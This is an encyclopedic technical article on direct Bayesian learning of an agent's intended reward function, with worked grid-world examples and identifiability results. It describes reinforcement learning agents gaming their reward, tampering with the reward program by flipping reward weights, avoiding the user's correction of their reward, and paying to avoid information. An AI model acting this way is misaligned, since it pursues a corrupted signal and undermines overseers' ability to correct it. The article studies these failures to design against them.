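# Direct Bayesian learning of the intended reward function

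## The intended reward function and the data about it

Direct Bayesian learning of the intended reward function is a design for artificial agents that start out unsure of their goal. The agent keeps a probability distribution over what its principal, the person or group it should serve, might want. It updates this distribution on what the principal says and does, and acts in the way that scores best on average across the possibilities. The design comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. It responds to an old problem in that field. The reward an agent receives can fail to match the outcome its owner wanted, sometimes because of the agent's own actions.

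### States, actions and reward

Reinforcement learning usually describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has a set of possible states of the agent's surroundings and a set of actions. At each time step the agent takes an action a in state s, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A reward function R(s) assigns a number to each state. The whole run of time steps is an episode, and the agent tries to maximize the expected total reward over an episode.

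A policy is a rule for choosing actions. When the agent knows both T and R, it can choose well from only the present state and the number of steps left. An agent that does not know the reward function also needs to consider earlier states and signals, because they carry information about what is worth pursuing. Its policy must therefore specify what it does after each possible history.

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, represent an unknown reward function with a fixed formula R, which the agent knows, and a reward parameter θ. Each value of θ picks out one reward function from the set the agent considers, so R(s; θ) is the reward of state s if θ is the right value. The value θ* picks out the intended reward function, so R(s; θ*) is the reward that s deserves given what the principal really wants.

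The agent never observes θ*. An ordinary agent observes the output of an implemented reward function, the program or learned model that computes the reward signal. This function has its own parameter, θₜ, which can change over time. At step t, the agent receives R(sₜ; θₜ) whether or not θₜ equals θ*.

Problems arise when the two differ. In an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, forever. This is reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function without changing it. In reward tampering, the agent changes the process that computes the reward. For instance, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, and Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent could use it to raise the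 score directly.

### Rocks and diamonds

Both failures fit into a toy world that Everitt and Hutter use throughout their paper. It is a small grid in the style of Sokoban, the puzzle game about pushing crates, with one agent, one diamond, three rocks and a goal area. The principal wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. At each time step the intended reward is therefore

(number of diamonds in the goal area) − (number of rocks in the goal area),

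which corresponds to θ* = (+1 for diamonds, −1 for rocks). The implemented reward has the same form with adjustable weights:

θ_diamond × (number of diamonds) + θ_rock × (number of rocks).

Each of the two weights sits on its own tile of the grid and flips between +1 and −1 whenever the agent stands on that tile. The tiles represent the fact that any real-world robot's reward program runs on a physical computer somewhere in the robot's environment, where a sufficiently capable agent could access it.

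In the paper's first version, the weights start out correct. In the March 2021 revision, which added Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna as authors, the implemented function starts out wrongly rewarding rocks. The revision also adds the user to the grid. Visiting the user sets the weights to what the user intends, so the agent can have them corrected as well as tamper with them.

A standard agent, which maximises the reward it receives, will make a detour to flip a weight of −1, because every item of that type then adds to its reward instead of reducing it. It will leave a weight of +1 alone. The agent therefore ends up with both weights at +1 and carries everything it can to the goal area. If all four items fit, it receives a reward of 4 at every step from then on, while the intended reward of the same state is 1 − 3 = −2. Delivering only the diamond would have given an intended reward of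 +1. The agent also has no reason to seek out the user's correction of the rock weight, because each of the three rocks would then reduce its reward.

The agent is pursuing the objective it was given, so this behaviour doesn't require malice or a faulty learning algorithm, and a more capable agent would do it faster. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, report experiments in a related grid, modelled on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, where the agent changes the rules by pushing words around. The standard agent quickly discovered that it could get more reward by pushing the reward word and then collecting rocks. It received more reward than the other agent they tested, which chose each action by the reward description in force at that moment, but delivered far fewer diamonds.

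### Paths from decision to reward

One can find the bad strategy by inspection in a grid this small, but in anything larger it helps to have a general way of spotting where such strategies might come from. Everitt and Hutter use causal influence diagrams for this. A causal influence diagram is a set of nodes joined by arrows, with no loops. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamond-shaped nodes are the quantities it maximises (here, the rewards), and round nodes are everything else. Arrows into round or diamond-shaped nodes represent causal influence, while arrows into decisions mark what the agent knows when it decides and are dotted by convention.

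The agent can only affect what lies downstream of its decisions. It also has no use for affecting anything that does not lead on to a reward. So the things to look for are the nodes on a directed path, a chain of arrows all pointing the same way, that runs from a decision to a reward. In the rocks-and-diamonds world there are two such chains from the first action to the next reward:

- action → state of the grid → reward
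- action → implemented reward parameter → reward

The agent earns reward in the first chain by moving objects, as the principal hoped. The second chain is tampering. The principal cares about what is in the goal area and rarely about how the tiles are set, so a safe design would keep the first chain and remove the second.

Designers could try to block the second chain by encrypting the reward program or locking it away. Everitt and colleagues do not expect this to keep working as agents become more capable, since a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. They prefer to change the agent's objective so that the chain no longer leads to anything the agent is maximising.

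A directed path suggests that the agent can have an incentive to tamper, but doesn't prove it. If the implemented function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the second chain would still be in the diagram, but the agent would gain nothing by tampering. The analysis is also about incentives, which indicate how an agent behaves as its capability grows without limit. The behavior of a particular trained system also depends on its training data, its learning algorithm and even the random seed.

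### The principal's data as evidence

An agent that does not take the implemented reward at face value needs another source of information about θ*. That source is the principal's data, D, which is whatever the agent receives that bears on what the principal wants. The principal might demonstrate the task, say which of two courses of action was better, give instructions in words, or simply go about their own activities while the agent watches. A numerical score also counts as data, but it is a poor kind. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, observe that an agent with only scores has essentially no chance of telling a good situation from a bad one in which something has corrupted the score. Demonstrations and comparisons can inform the agent about situations other than the one it is in, so it can check one piece of data against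 another.

Bayesian inference turns such data into a belief about θ* by combining a prior and a likelihood. The prior is the probability the agent gives to each θ before it sees the data. The likelihood is the probability, for each θ, that the principal would say or do what was observed if that θ were the true one. Multiplying the two for each θ and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the posterior, the agent's belief after seeing the data.

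Suppose the agent in the grid is sure that diamonds are good but assigns probability 0.5 each to rocks being bad (−1) and good (+1). It then sees the principal walk past a rock without picking it up. Suppose a principal who dislikes rocks in the goal area would do this with probability 0.9, and one who likes them would do it with probability 0.3, because they might be busy or not notice the rock. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for bad and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for good. After rescaling these to sum to 1, the agent believes with probability 0.75 that rocks are bad. If the principal passes a second rock, and the two occasions are independent given θ, that probability rises to 0.9.

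The strength of the evidence depends entirely on how the two likelihoods compare. An observation that is equally probable under both hypotheses leaves the belief unchanged, however emphatic it sounds. In Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report, a hypothetical robot finds paperclips easier to make than pencils, so it asks its supervisor a question phrased so that the answer is almost bound to be "paperclips". Counting that answer as evidence for paperclips would be a mistake. A learner with the right likelihood learns nothing from it, because the supervisor would have said "paperclips" in any case.

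The designer has to specify how the principal's behaviour depends on θ*, including the figures of nine in ten and three in ten, and the whole construction relies on that specification. An agent can learn how its grid works by trying things and seeing what happens, but it cannot learn this dependence the same way because it never observes θ* alongside the behaviour.

### The proposal and its origins

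In direct Bayesian learning, the agent begins with a prior over the reward parameter θ* and a likelihood that specifies how the principal's data depend on θ*. As data arrive, the agent updates the prior to a posterior by Bayes' rule. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected intended reward, taking into account what it would learn while following that policy.

The agent no longer has a separate reward signal to maximise. In the causal influence diagram, the rewards now depend on the state and on θ* itself, and no arrow leads from any action to θ*. Oddly, the agent therefore never knows exactly how much reward it is accumulating, and often does not find out even when the episode ends.

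Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process, and gave three algorithms for it. They found that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. Russell had already noticed in 1998 that the problem has no unique answer, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recall in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, and this remains true even with perfect information about the optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose a reward function that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from inferior ones. A Bayesian agent doesn't need to choose, because it can keep all the candidates along with their probabilities.

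Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) made the unknown goal part of the agent's own objective. Dewey worried that reinforcement learners far more intelligent than people would maximise expected reward, a goal that would not match human goals, and he proposed replacing them with "value learners". These agents could learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, provided the designers gave them "an idea of what constitutes evidence" about it. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recast the problem as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game between a human who knows the reward parameter and a robot that does not. It remains the best-known instance of the approach.

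The more immediate predecessor is the "integrated Bayesian reward predictor" in Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report. A reward predictor learns from human data and rewards the agent accordingly. Engineers usually build it as a separate module, perhaps with its own neural network, which is convenient but can lead the agent to try to outsmart the module. Everitt and Hutter instead proposed that a single Bayesian reasoner do the work of both the agent and the module. It scores a history by averaging the rewards that the candidate reward functions would assign, weighted by the posterior. They acknowledged that systems are easier to build in separate parts and that full Bayesian reasoning is often computationally intractable.

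Their 2019 paper superseded that report and at first presented the idea as "uninfluenceable reward modeling". The four-author revision introduced the name "direct learning" and an algorithm headed "Direct Bayesian learning of the intended reward function". Everitt, Hutter and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version, *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in November 2021.

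## The posterior over reward parameters

The pseudocode that Everitt and Hutter give for a direct learning agent starts from Bayes' rule. The agent takes a whole history, meaning the states it has passed through, the data it has received from the principal and the actions it has taken, and assigns each reward parameter θ the probability

P(θ | states, data, actions) ∝ P(θ) × P(states, data | θ, actions).

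The sign ∝ means "is proportional to": the agent still has to divide by the total over all θ.

The agent's policy does not appear in the formula, even though it influenced what happened. To see why, call the policy π and write out the probability of a single time step if θ is right:

π(aₜ | history so far) × T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × P(dₜ₊₁ | θ, sₜ, aₜ).

The first factor is the probability that the agent picks action aₜ. The agent chooses based only on what it has seen, which does not include θ*, so this factor is the same for every candidate θ and cancels when the agent divides by the total. The transition probability T also cancels, under Everitt and Hutter's assumption that the principal's wishes do not affect how the surroundings change. The posterior is therefore proportional to the prior multiplied by one factor P(dₜ₊₁ | θ, sₜ, aₜ) for each piece of data.

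Two agents with different policies therefore reach the same belief if they go through the same history. Suppose one agent consults the principal at every opportunity and the other hardly ever does. If both ask the same question in the same situation and get the same answer, they learn the same amount from it. The actions still appear in the formula because the answer to a leading question is weaker evidence than the answer to a neutral one.

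### A likelihood for the principal's actions

The formula requires a likelihood. When the data are the principal's own actions, the usual choice goes back to *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), which combined Bayes' rule with inferring rewards from behaviour. To illustrate the degeneracy that Ng and Russell had found, the paper describes an expert who keeps choosing an action that cycles through three states. A high reward at any one of the three would explain this behaviour.

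Their likelihood uses the optimal Q-value, Q*(s, a; θ). This is the total reward that the principal can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, if θ is right. Rewards that come later count for less: each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A Boltzmann-rational principal in state s then chooses action a with probability

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q*(s, a; θ)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b; θ)),

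where the sum runs over all the actions b available in s. At β = 0 the principal chooses at random. As β grows, the principal picks the best action more and more reliably, and costly mistakes become rare sooner than cheap ones. Whether real people choose like this is another matter. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the principal is not exploring and behaves the same way every time a state recurs, so the likelihood of a series of actions is the product of the likelihoods of the single actions.

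The denominator depends on θ, although Ramachandran and Amir write it as a constant. Treating it as a constant would let a reward function look better just by assigning more reward everywhere. For example, adding 10 to the reward of every state raises all the Q-values equally and predicts exactly the same behaviour, but it increases the numerator. More recent papers, such as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026), write the sum out in full.

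In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the agent initially gives probability 0.6 to the principal wanting diamonds and 0.4 to the principal wanting rocks. Moving the right object is worth +1, moving the wrong one is worth −1, and the move has no later consequences. The agent sees the principal move a diamond. A principal who wants diamonds does this with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)), and one who wants rocks does it with probability exp(−β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)). The first probability is exp(2β) times the second. Since the prior odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, the posterior odds in favour of diamonds are 1.5 × exp(2β).

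| β | Chance of moving a diamond if the principal wants diamonds | Chance of moving a diamond if the principal wants rocks | Posterior probability of diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

At β = 0 the agent learns nothing, because a principal who acts at random would act the same way under either hypothesis. Two diamond moves at β = 1 give the same posterior as one at β = 2. If the principal had moved a rock instead, the probability of diamonds would have dropped to about 0.17 at β = 1 and 0.03 at β = 2. So β determines how much a single action can change the agent's beliefs, and if a designer sets it too high, the agent will treat a mistake by the principal as strong evidence of what the principal wants.

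### Priors and sampling

With two hypotheses, the prior is a single number. Ramachandran and Amir let every state have its own reward, so someone has to choose the prior's shape. They suggest a uniform distribution when the designer knows only a maximum reward. If most states probably don't matter, they prefer a distribution that peaks at zero. For tasks with a few goals, they use one with peaks at the low and high ends. When the principal acts optimally and the agent knows the principal's entire policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm from 2000 returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. The algorithm's heuristic therefore amounts to an unstated prior. Ramachandran and Amir consider the most probable function a poor summary of the posterior, which typically has several peaks.

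A separate reward for each of N states also makes the posterior hard to compute. Dividing by the total now means integrating over an N-dimensional space, and each point in that space requires the optimal Q-values for a different reward function. Their solution is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a way of drawing samples from a distribution without knowing its total. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, goes as follows:

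1. Start at a random reward function on a fine grid of possibilities, and find the best policy for it.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward function at random, and check whether the old policy is still the best. If it isn't, repair it, which usually takes only a few steps because neighbours tend to have similar best policies.
3. Divide the posterior probability of the new reward function by that of the old one. Move if the ratio is above 1; otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio.
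4. Repeat from step 2.

In the long run the walk spends time at each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability, so the reward functions it visits serve as samples from the posterior. The unknown total cancels in the ratio. For a uniform prior and suitably small rewards, Ramachandran and Amir prove that the walk comes within ε of the right distribution in a number of steps that grows as N² log(1/ε), although their proof treats the awkward denominator as a constant. They tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using imperfect behaviour from a learner stopped short of the optimum and from a planner that looked only some steps ahead. The method recovered both rewards and policies substantially better than Ng and Russell's algorithm.

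Finding a new best policy again and again is expensive, and later methods avoid it by working backwards. If one knows the optimal Q-values, the reward follows in one line:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the best Q* in the next state).

ValueWalk, the method from *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), samples Q-values and derives the rewards from them, but it is still a random walk and performs poorly on large problems. Bajgar and colleagues replace the walk with a neural network that they train to output an approximate posterior over Q-values. Theirs is the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw pixels, in the Atari games *Pong* and *Space Invaders*.

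A fast approximation can be badly overconfident. Bajgar and colleagues checked for this in 100 random gridworlds, each with five short demonstrations. They counted how often a state's true reward fell inside the range to which a method assigned 90% probability. It did so 90% of the time for their method, 89% for ValueWalk, and 52% for AVRIL, an earlier fast method. An agent using AVRIL's posterior would therefore treat many questions about its principal as settled when they were not.

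### What unlimited data leave open

Even with an exact posterior, the right likelihood and no end of data, the agent may never find out θ*. Dividing the posterior of one parameter by that of another gives

P(θ₁ | data) / P(θ₂ | data) = [P(θ₁) / P(θ₂)] × [P(data | θ₁) / P(data | θ₂)].

If every possible dataset has the same probability under θ₁ as under θ₂, the last bracket is always 1 and the ratio stays at its prior value. Data can eliminate every other candidate but cannot shift probability between these two. If the designer began with odds of 3 to 1, the odds are still 3 to 1 after a million demonstrations.

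Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, identified which reward functions common kinds of data cannot distinguish. The simplest case is rescaling. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes which policy is best, so a principal who always acts optimally reveals nothing about the scale. A Boltzmann-rational principal does reveal it if the agent knows β. In the example above, with β = 1, the reward gap between the options must be 2 if the principal moves the diamond 88% of the time, and 4 if the principal moves it 98% of the time. In general, if the principal picks the better of two options with probability p, the gap is (1/β) × log(p / (1 − p)).

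As Skalse and colleagues point out, noisy comparisons between courses of events therefore contain more information than perfect ones. Perfect comparisons give only a ranking, whereas the frequency of errors shows how far apart the options are. This result depends on the exact form of the noise and on each comparison being repeated many times. If β is unknown, the agent still learns the relative sizes of the gaps, but not their overall scale, because β always appears multiplied by the rewards. If the agent must learn the principal's whole pattern of errors along with the rewards, it faces a deeper problem, because different combinations of values and biases can produce the same choices.

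Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, is a less obvious change to the reward function. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that the additions cancel in pairs along a path, apart from −Φ at the start and a final term that discounting shrinks to zero. (In an episode of fixed length, Φ has to be zero at the end.) Every policy with the same starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can collect positive additions on particular steps of a loop but cannot raise its total by repeating the loop.

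Noise in the principal's behaviour doesn't help distinguish a reward function from a shaped version of it. Shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from Q*(s, a) for every action a. The factor exp(−βΦ(s)) then appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, so it cancels. The principal therefore makes the same choices, including mistakes, with the same probabilities.

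For example, suppose the principal stands at a junction with two doors. The left door opens onto a one-way corridor that leads to a room with a diamond, where the episode ends. The right door opens onto an empty room. Under θ₁, the principal gets a reward of 1 for being in the diamond room. Under θ₂, the principal gets no reward for the diamond, but gets a reward of γ for being in the corridor. From the junction, the left door is worth γ² under both parameters, and the corridor offers no choices. The two parameters are shaped versions of each other, with Φ equal to 1 in the diamond room and 0 elsewhere, so observing the principal in this building cannot distinguish them.

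Both parameters assign rewards to states alone, like the reward functions R(s; θ) in the reward tampering paper. This restriction rules out many shaped alternatives, but how many depends on the environment. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour determines a state-only reward function up to an added constant exactly when constant potentials Φ are the only ones for which Φ(s) − γ × (expected Φ of the next state) does not depend on the action taken in s. The one-way corridor violates this condition because all actions in a given state lead to the same next state. A designer can also remove the ambiguity by leaving θ₂ out of the agent's hypotheses, but this assumes an answer that the data could not have provided.

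Finally, states that never occur can leave some rewards undetermined. A Boltzmann-rational principal takes every action some of the time, so it eventually visits every reachable state. Skalse and colleagues show that in this case only the rewards of unreachable states remain undetermined. An optimal principal leaves more rewards undetermined because it never visits some of the states it could reach. The agent can infer that those states aren't worth visiting, but often can't tell whether they are dull or terrible.

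### When the ambiguity changes the best policy

Skalse and colleagues propose that the ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all the reward functions that fit the data give the same answer. Most kinds of data meet this condition when the purpose is to find the best policy in the environment where the principal acted, because rescaled and shaped reward functions share their best policies and the rewards of unreachable states make no difference. Perfect comparisons are an exception. An agent that knows only that the principal ranks a diamond above nothing and nothing above a rock can't tell whether to take a gamble with even odds of a diamond or a rock.

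θ₁ and θ₂ can recommend different doors in a new environment, for example if builders reconnect the corridor so that it leads to the empty room and give the diamond room its own door. Shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy under any transition probabilities only when the added reward depends on where each move actually ends up. Under θ₂, the corridor gives a reward of γ whatever comes after it, so the rewards still reflect the old floor plan.

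A related failure occurs when the reward depends on where an action leads. Suppose an action leads to one of two places with equal probability. Rewards of +1 and −1 for the two places have the same average as rewards of 0 and 0, so the principal behaves the same way under both. If the action later leads to the first place every time, the first reward function gives 1 and the second gives 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any state and action whose transition probabilities have changed, and for any number, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives that number as the expected reward. The result does not apply to rewards that depend only on the state, or only on the state and action.

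An agent more capable than the principal may also reach states that the principal could not. If the agent can open a door that the principal never could, the principal's behaviour provides no direct evidence about the rewards of the states behind it. The agent's posterior over those rewards equals its prior, unless the prior ties those states to familiar ones, for instance by giving diamonds the same value everywhere.

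Averaging over hypotheses also makes the scale of rewards matter. Rescaled versions of one reward function have the same best policy, but if the remaining hypotheses differ in more than scale, those with larger rewards have more influence on the agent's choice. Suppose the agent assigns 90% probability to the principal wanting diamonds, with rewards of ±1, and 10% to the principal wanting rocks, with rewards of ±20. Moving a rock then has an expected reward of 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, and moving a diamond has −1.1, so the agent moves the rock. When the data cannot determine the scale, this choice is determined by the prior. Shaping doesn't cause this problem in a fixed environment, since it adds the same amount to every policy's return.

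Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much loss the remaining ambiguity could cause. For each possible choice, they find the greatest loss under any reward function that fits the data, and they pick the choice that minimizes this loss. If even that loss is too large, the data are not informative enough for the job. They consider the worst case because they do not assume a probability distribution over the reward functions. A direct learning agent does have one, but where the data cannot distinguish between reward functions, their relative probabilities come only from the designer's prior.

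### Varying the environment

The most direct remedy is to watch the principal in more than one environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish the ambiguity this can remove from the ambiguity it cannot. If the principal acts optimally, behavior never reveals the reward function's scale or an added constant, but they treat these as a choice of units, like counting in dollars or cents. The remaining ambiguity comes from having run too few experiments. In one of their mazes, a person always takes the shortest path to a square x, which could mean that only x is rewarding or that a square y on the way is rewarding too. Moving the walls reveals that y has value, and that the person prefers y to x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

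Amin and Singh then ask how many environments an experimenter would need if they could build any environment. Their procedure first offers the principal choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, until it finds the best and worst states. For every other state, it offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the principal is indifferent. This determines the rewards of d states to within ε, using a number of environments that grows only as log(d/ε). Nobody has that much control over a real principal's surroundings, but even moving the walls of a maze helps. In 10 × 10 mazes where the best square was worth 10, their best attempt to learn from a single maze still got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5.

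Cao and colleagues obtained a similar result for principals whose choices are noisy. Observing the principal in two sufficiently different environments is enough to recover the reward up to a constant, and so is observing the principal in one environment under two different discount factors. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that the different environments could be one person's surroundings as they change over time, provided that the person adapts and still wants the same things. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) observes that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in its original form, keeps the ambiguity even though the principal helps on purpose, because it takes place in one environment.

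Demonstrations take human time, so it helps to choose the environments well. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) presents a method that cycles through a fixed list of environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then always requests a demonstration in the environment that would add the most information. In the paper's experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward function that transferred equally well. The analysis also shows that if two reward functions would lead the principal to behave identically in every environment on the list, further demonstrations cannot distinguish them. This can leave a permanent error in an environment outside the list.

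## Subjective expected reward and the choice of a policy

An agent with a posterior over reward parameters still needs a way to choose a policy. In Algorithm 4, Everitt and Hutter's pseudocode for direct Bayesian learning, the agent simulates how the rest of the episode might go under each policy it could follow. It then works out what it would believe about θ* by the end of the episode and uses that belief to score the states along the way.

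### Scoring a complete history

The agent needs a prior over θ, the reward formula R, and a record of the states, data and actions up to the present step t. It also needs a predictive model, which gives the probability of any series of states, data and actions for each θ and each policy π. The episode has m steps, so a complete history h consists of the real record up to step t and a simulated continuation from t + 1 to m. The algorithm then has four parts:

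1. For any complete history h, compute the posterior P(θ | h) by Bayes' rule, treating the simulated data just like real data.
2. For each state sᵢ on that history, compute the subjective expected reward, which is the reward of the state averaged over that posterior: U(sᵢ | h) = Σ_θ P(θ | h) × R(sᵢ; θ).
3. For each possible policy π, add up U(sᵢ | h) over the steps still to come, and average the total over all the ways the episode could continue under π. The result is the policy's value, V(π).
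4. Find the policy with the highest value and take the action it prescribes now.

The last line of the pseudocode gives the chosen action as a function of the current state alone. The policy must also depend on the data, because otherwise the principal's answers could never change what the agent does.

In the second part, the agent scores every state using the belief it would hold at the end of the episode, including states from much earlier. Suppose that in one simulated history the agent pushes a rock into the goal area at step 3 and the principal complains about it at step 8. The rock then lowers the agent's score from step 3 onwards, even though the agent had no reason at the time to think the move was bad. In another simulated history, where the principal is delighted, the same move raises the score.

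### Why this equals expected intended reward

The agent never observes θ*, so it may seem odd that averaging its own future opinions should lead it to what the principal wants. The justification is the law of iterated expectations, which says that the average of a quantity equals the average of its conditional averages, weighted by how probable each condition is. (A school's average mark is the average of its class averages, weighted by class size.) Here each complete history is a condition. For any future step i,

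E[U(Sᵢ | H) | past, π] = E[ E[R(Sᵢ; θ*) | H] | past, π ] = E[R(Sᵢ; θ*) | past, π],

where capital letters mark quantities that are still uncertain. The first equality only writes out the definition of U, and the second is the law. Adding up over the remaining steps shows that V(π) is exactly the intended reward that the agent expects from following π.

The second equality requires the inner and outer averages to come from the same joint probability model, so the agent must predict the principal's answers with the same prior and likelihood that it will use to interpret them. Because the policy cancels out of the posterior, the agent can use the same function U for every policy it compares.

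V(π) is the agent's expectation of intended reward even if the joint model is false. If the likelihood is wrong, that expectation is mistaken.

The same law implies that every policy would keep its value if the agent scored each state by its belief at the time of reaching it, using only the data up to step i. Everitt and Hutter use this form to describe how one might build such an agent in practice. A standard reinforcement learning agent could maximise a reward that it infers, step by step, from a predicted sequence of states, data and actions. The inference must apply the agent's current rule for learning from data to the predicted data, so that tampering with the rule would not raise the score.

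One can also estimate V(π) without computing U, by drawing a θ from the current posterior, simulating the principal and the rest of the episode as if that θ were true, and adding up the rewards under the same θ. The average of these totals over many draws approaches V(π). A commenter in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, describes an agent with this objective as imagining that someone has drawn one utility function from its prior and will score it on that function. Such an agent has a reason to find out which function was drawn, even if the designer adds no bonus for learning.

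### The value of asking

The agent in the earlier example is 60% sure the principal wants diamonds rather than rocks. The reward is +1 for moving the right object and −1 for moving the wrong one. The agent can move only one object, but it can first ask the principal which one to move. Asking reduces the reward by 0.1, and the principal answers truthfully.

If the agent moves the diamond without asking, it expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. Moving the rock without asking would be worth −0.2. If the agent asks first, the principal says "diamonds" in 60% of simulated histories. The posterior on diamonds then goes to 1, and the agent moves the diamond for a subjective expected reward of 1. In the other 40%, the principal says "rocks" and the agent moves the rock, also for 1. Asking reduces the reward by 0.1, so the value of asking first is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The agent would still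 ask if this reduction were any amount below 0.8.

Now suppose the principal's answer is right only 90% of the time, whichever object they want.

| Answer | Probability of hearing it | Posterior probability of diamonds | Best move | Subjective expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Diamonds" | 0.58 | 0.93 | Diamond | 0.86 |
| "Rocks" | 0.42 | 0.14 | Rock | 0.71 |

The probability of hearing "diamonds" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and the posterior after it is 0.54 / 0.58. Weighting the last column by the probabilities gives 0.8, and subtracting the cost leaves 0.7, which is still much better than 0.2. A direct calculation also gives 0.8 before the cost, because an agent that follows the answer is right nine times out of ten, which is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

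Asking stops being useful well before the principal's answers become random. If the principal is right less than 60% of the time, the agent still assigns diamonds the higher probability after hearing "rocks". It would move the diamond whatever it heard, so the answer has no value. Between 60% and 65%, the answer can change what the agent does, but the expected improvement is smaller than the 0.1 penalty for asking. Above 65%, the agent asks.

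So the agent values an answer only for the better decisions it allows. Armstrong (2015) draws the same conclusion in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. Agents of this type have no extra desire to know their own values, and one that could not affect the world would be indifferent to learning them.

### Scoring the future with today's estimate

Everitt and Hutter warn of an easy mistake in programming a direct learning agent, which is to have the agent evaluate simulated futures using its current best estimate of the reward function. The agent infers that estimate only from the data it has received so far, so the estimate leaves out the data the agent would receive in those futures.

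In the example, under today's estimate, moving the diamond is worth 0.2 and moving the rock is worth −0.2. If the estimate is frozen, these values apply in every simulated history, even those in which the principal has just said "rocks". A policy of asking and then doing as the principal says would move the diamond 60% of the time and the rock 40% of the time, so its score is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × (−0.2) − 0.1 = −0.06.

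| Policy | Scored with the belief it leads to | Scored with today's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Move the diamond now | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ask, then move the diamond whatever the answer | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ask, then follow a truthful answer | 0.9 | −0.06 |
| Ask, then follow an answer that is right 90% of the time | 0.7 | −0.07 |

The agent with the frozen estimate never asks, because moving the diamond at once has the highest score in the right-hand column. The two columns differ only for the policies that make use of the answer. The reason is that the frozen calculation multiplies two averages where it should average a product. For each state s it multiplies the probability of ending up in s by the average reward of s, as if the two were unrelated. But an agent that follows the principal's answers ends up moving rocks mainly when rocks are what the principal wants. The size of the error is

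Σ_s Cov(1[Sᵢ = s], R(s; θ*))

at each step i, where 1[Sᵢ = s] is 1 if the agent is in state s at that step and 0 otherwise, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. With a truthful answer the diamond and the rock each contribute 0.48, which makes up the whole gap between −0.06 and 0.9.

An agent with a frozen estimate can still learn. If somebody tells it what the principal wants, it updates its estimate and plans again. But it doesn't anticipate learning when it plans, so it won't give up anything in order to learn.

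How the agent treats a free answer depends on how it predicts its own behaviour. Everitt and Hutter call one version "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for time-inconsistency, the tendency of an agent with a changing objective to undo its earlier work. This version plans as if it would use today's estimate for all its later actions. It expects to move the diamond whatever the answer is, for an expected reward of 0.2, so it is indifferent to a free answer. Another version correctly predicts that it will do as the principal says, but still judges the outcome by today's estimate. It values a free answer at 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, compared with 0.2 for acting at once, so it would give up as much as 0.16 in expected reward to avoid hearing the answer.

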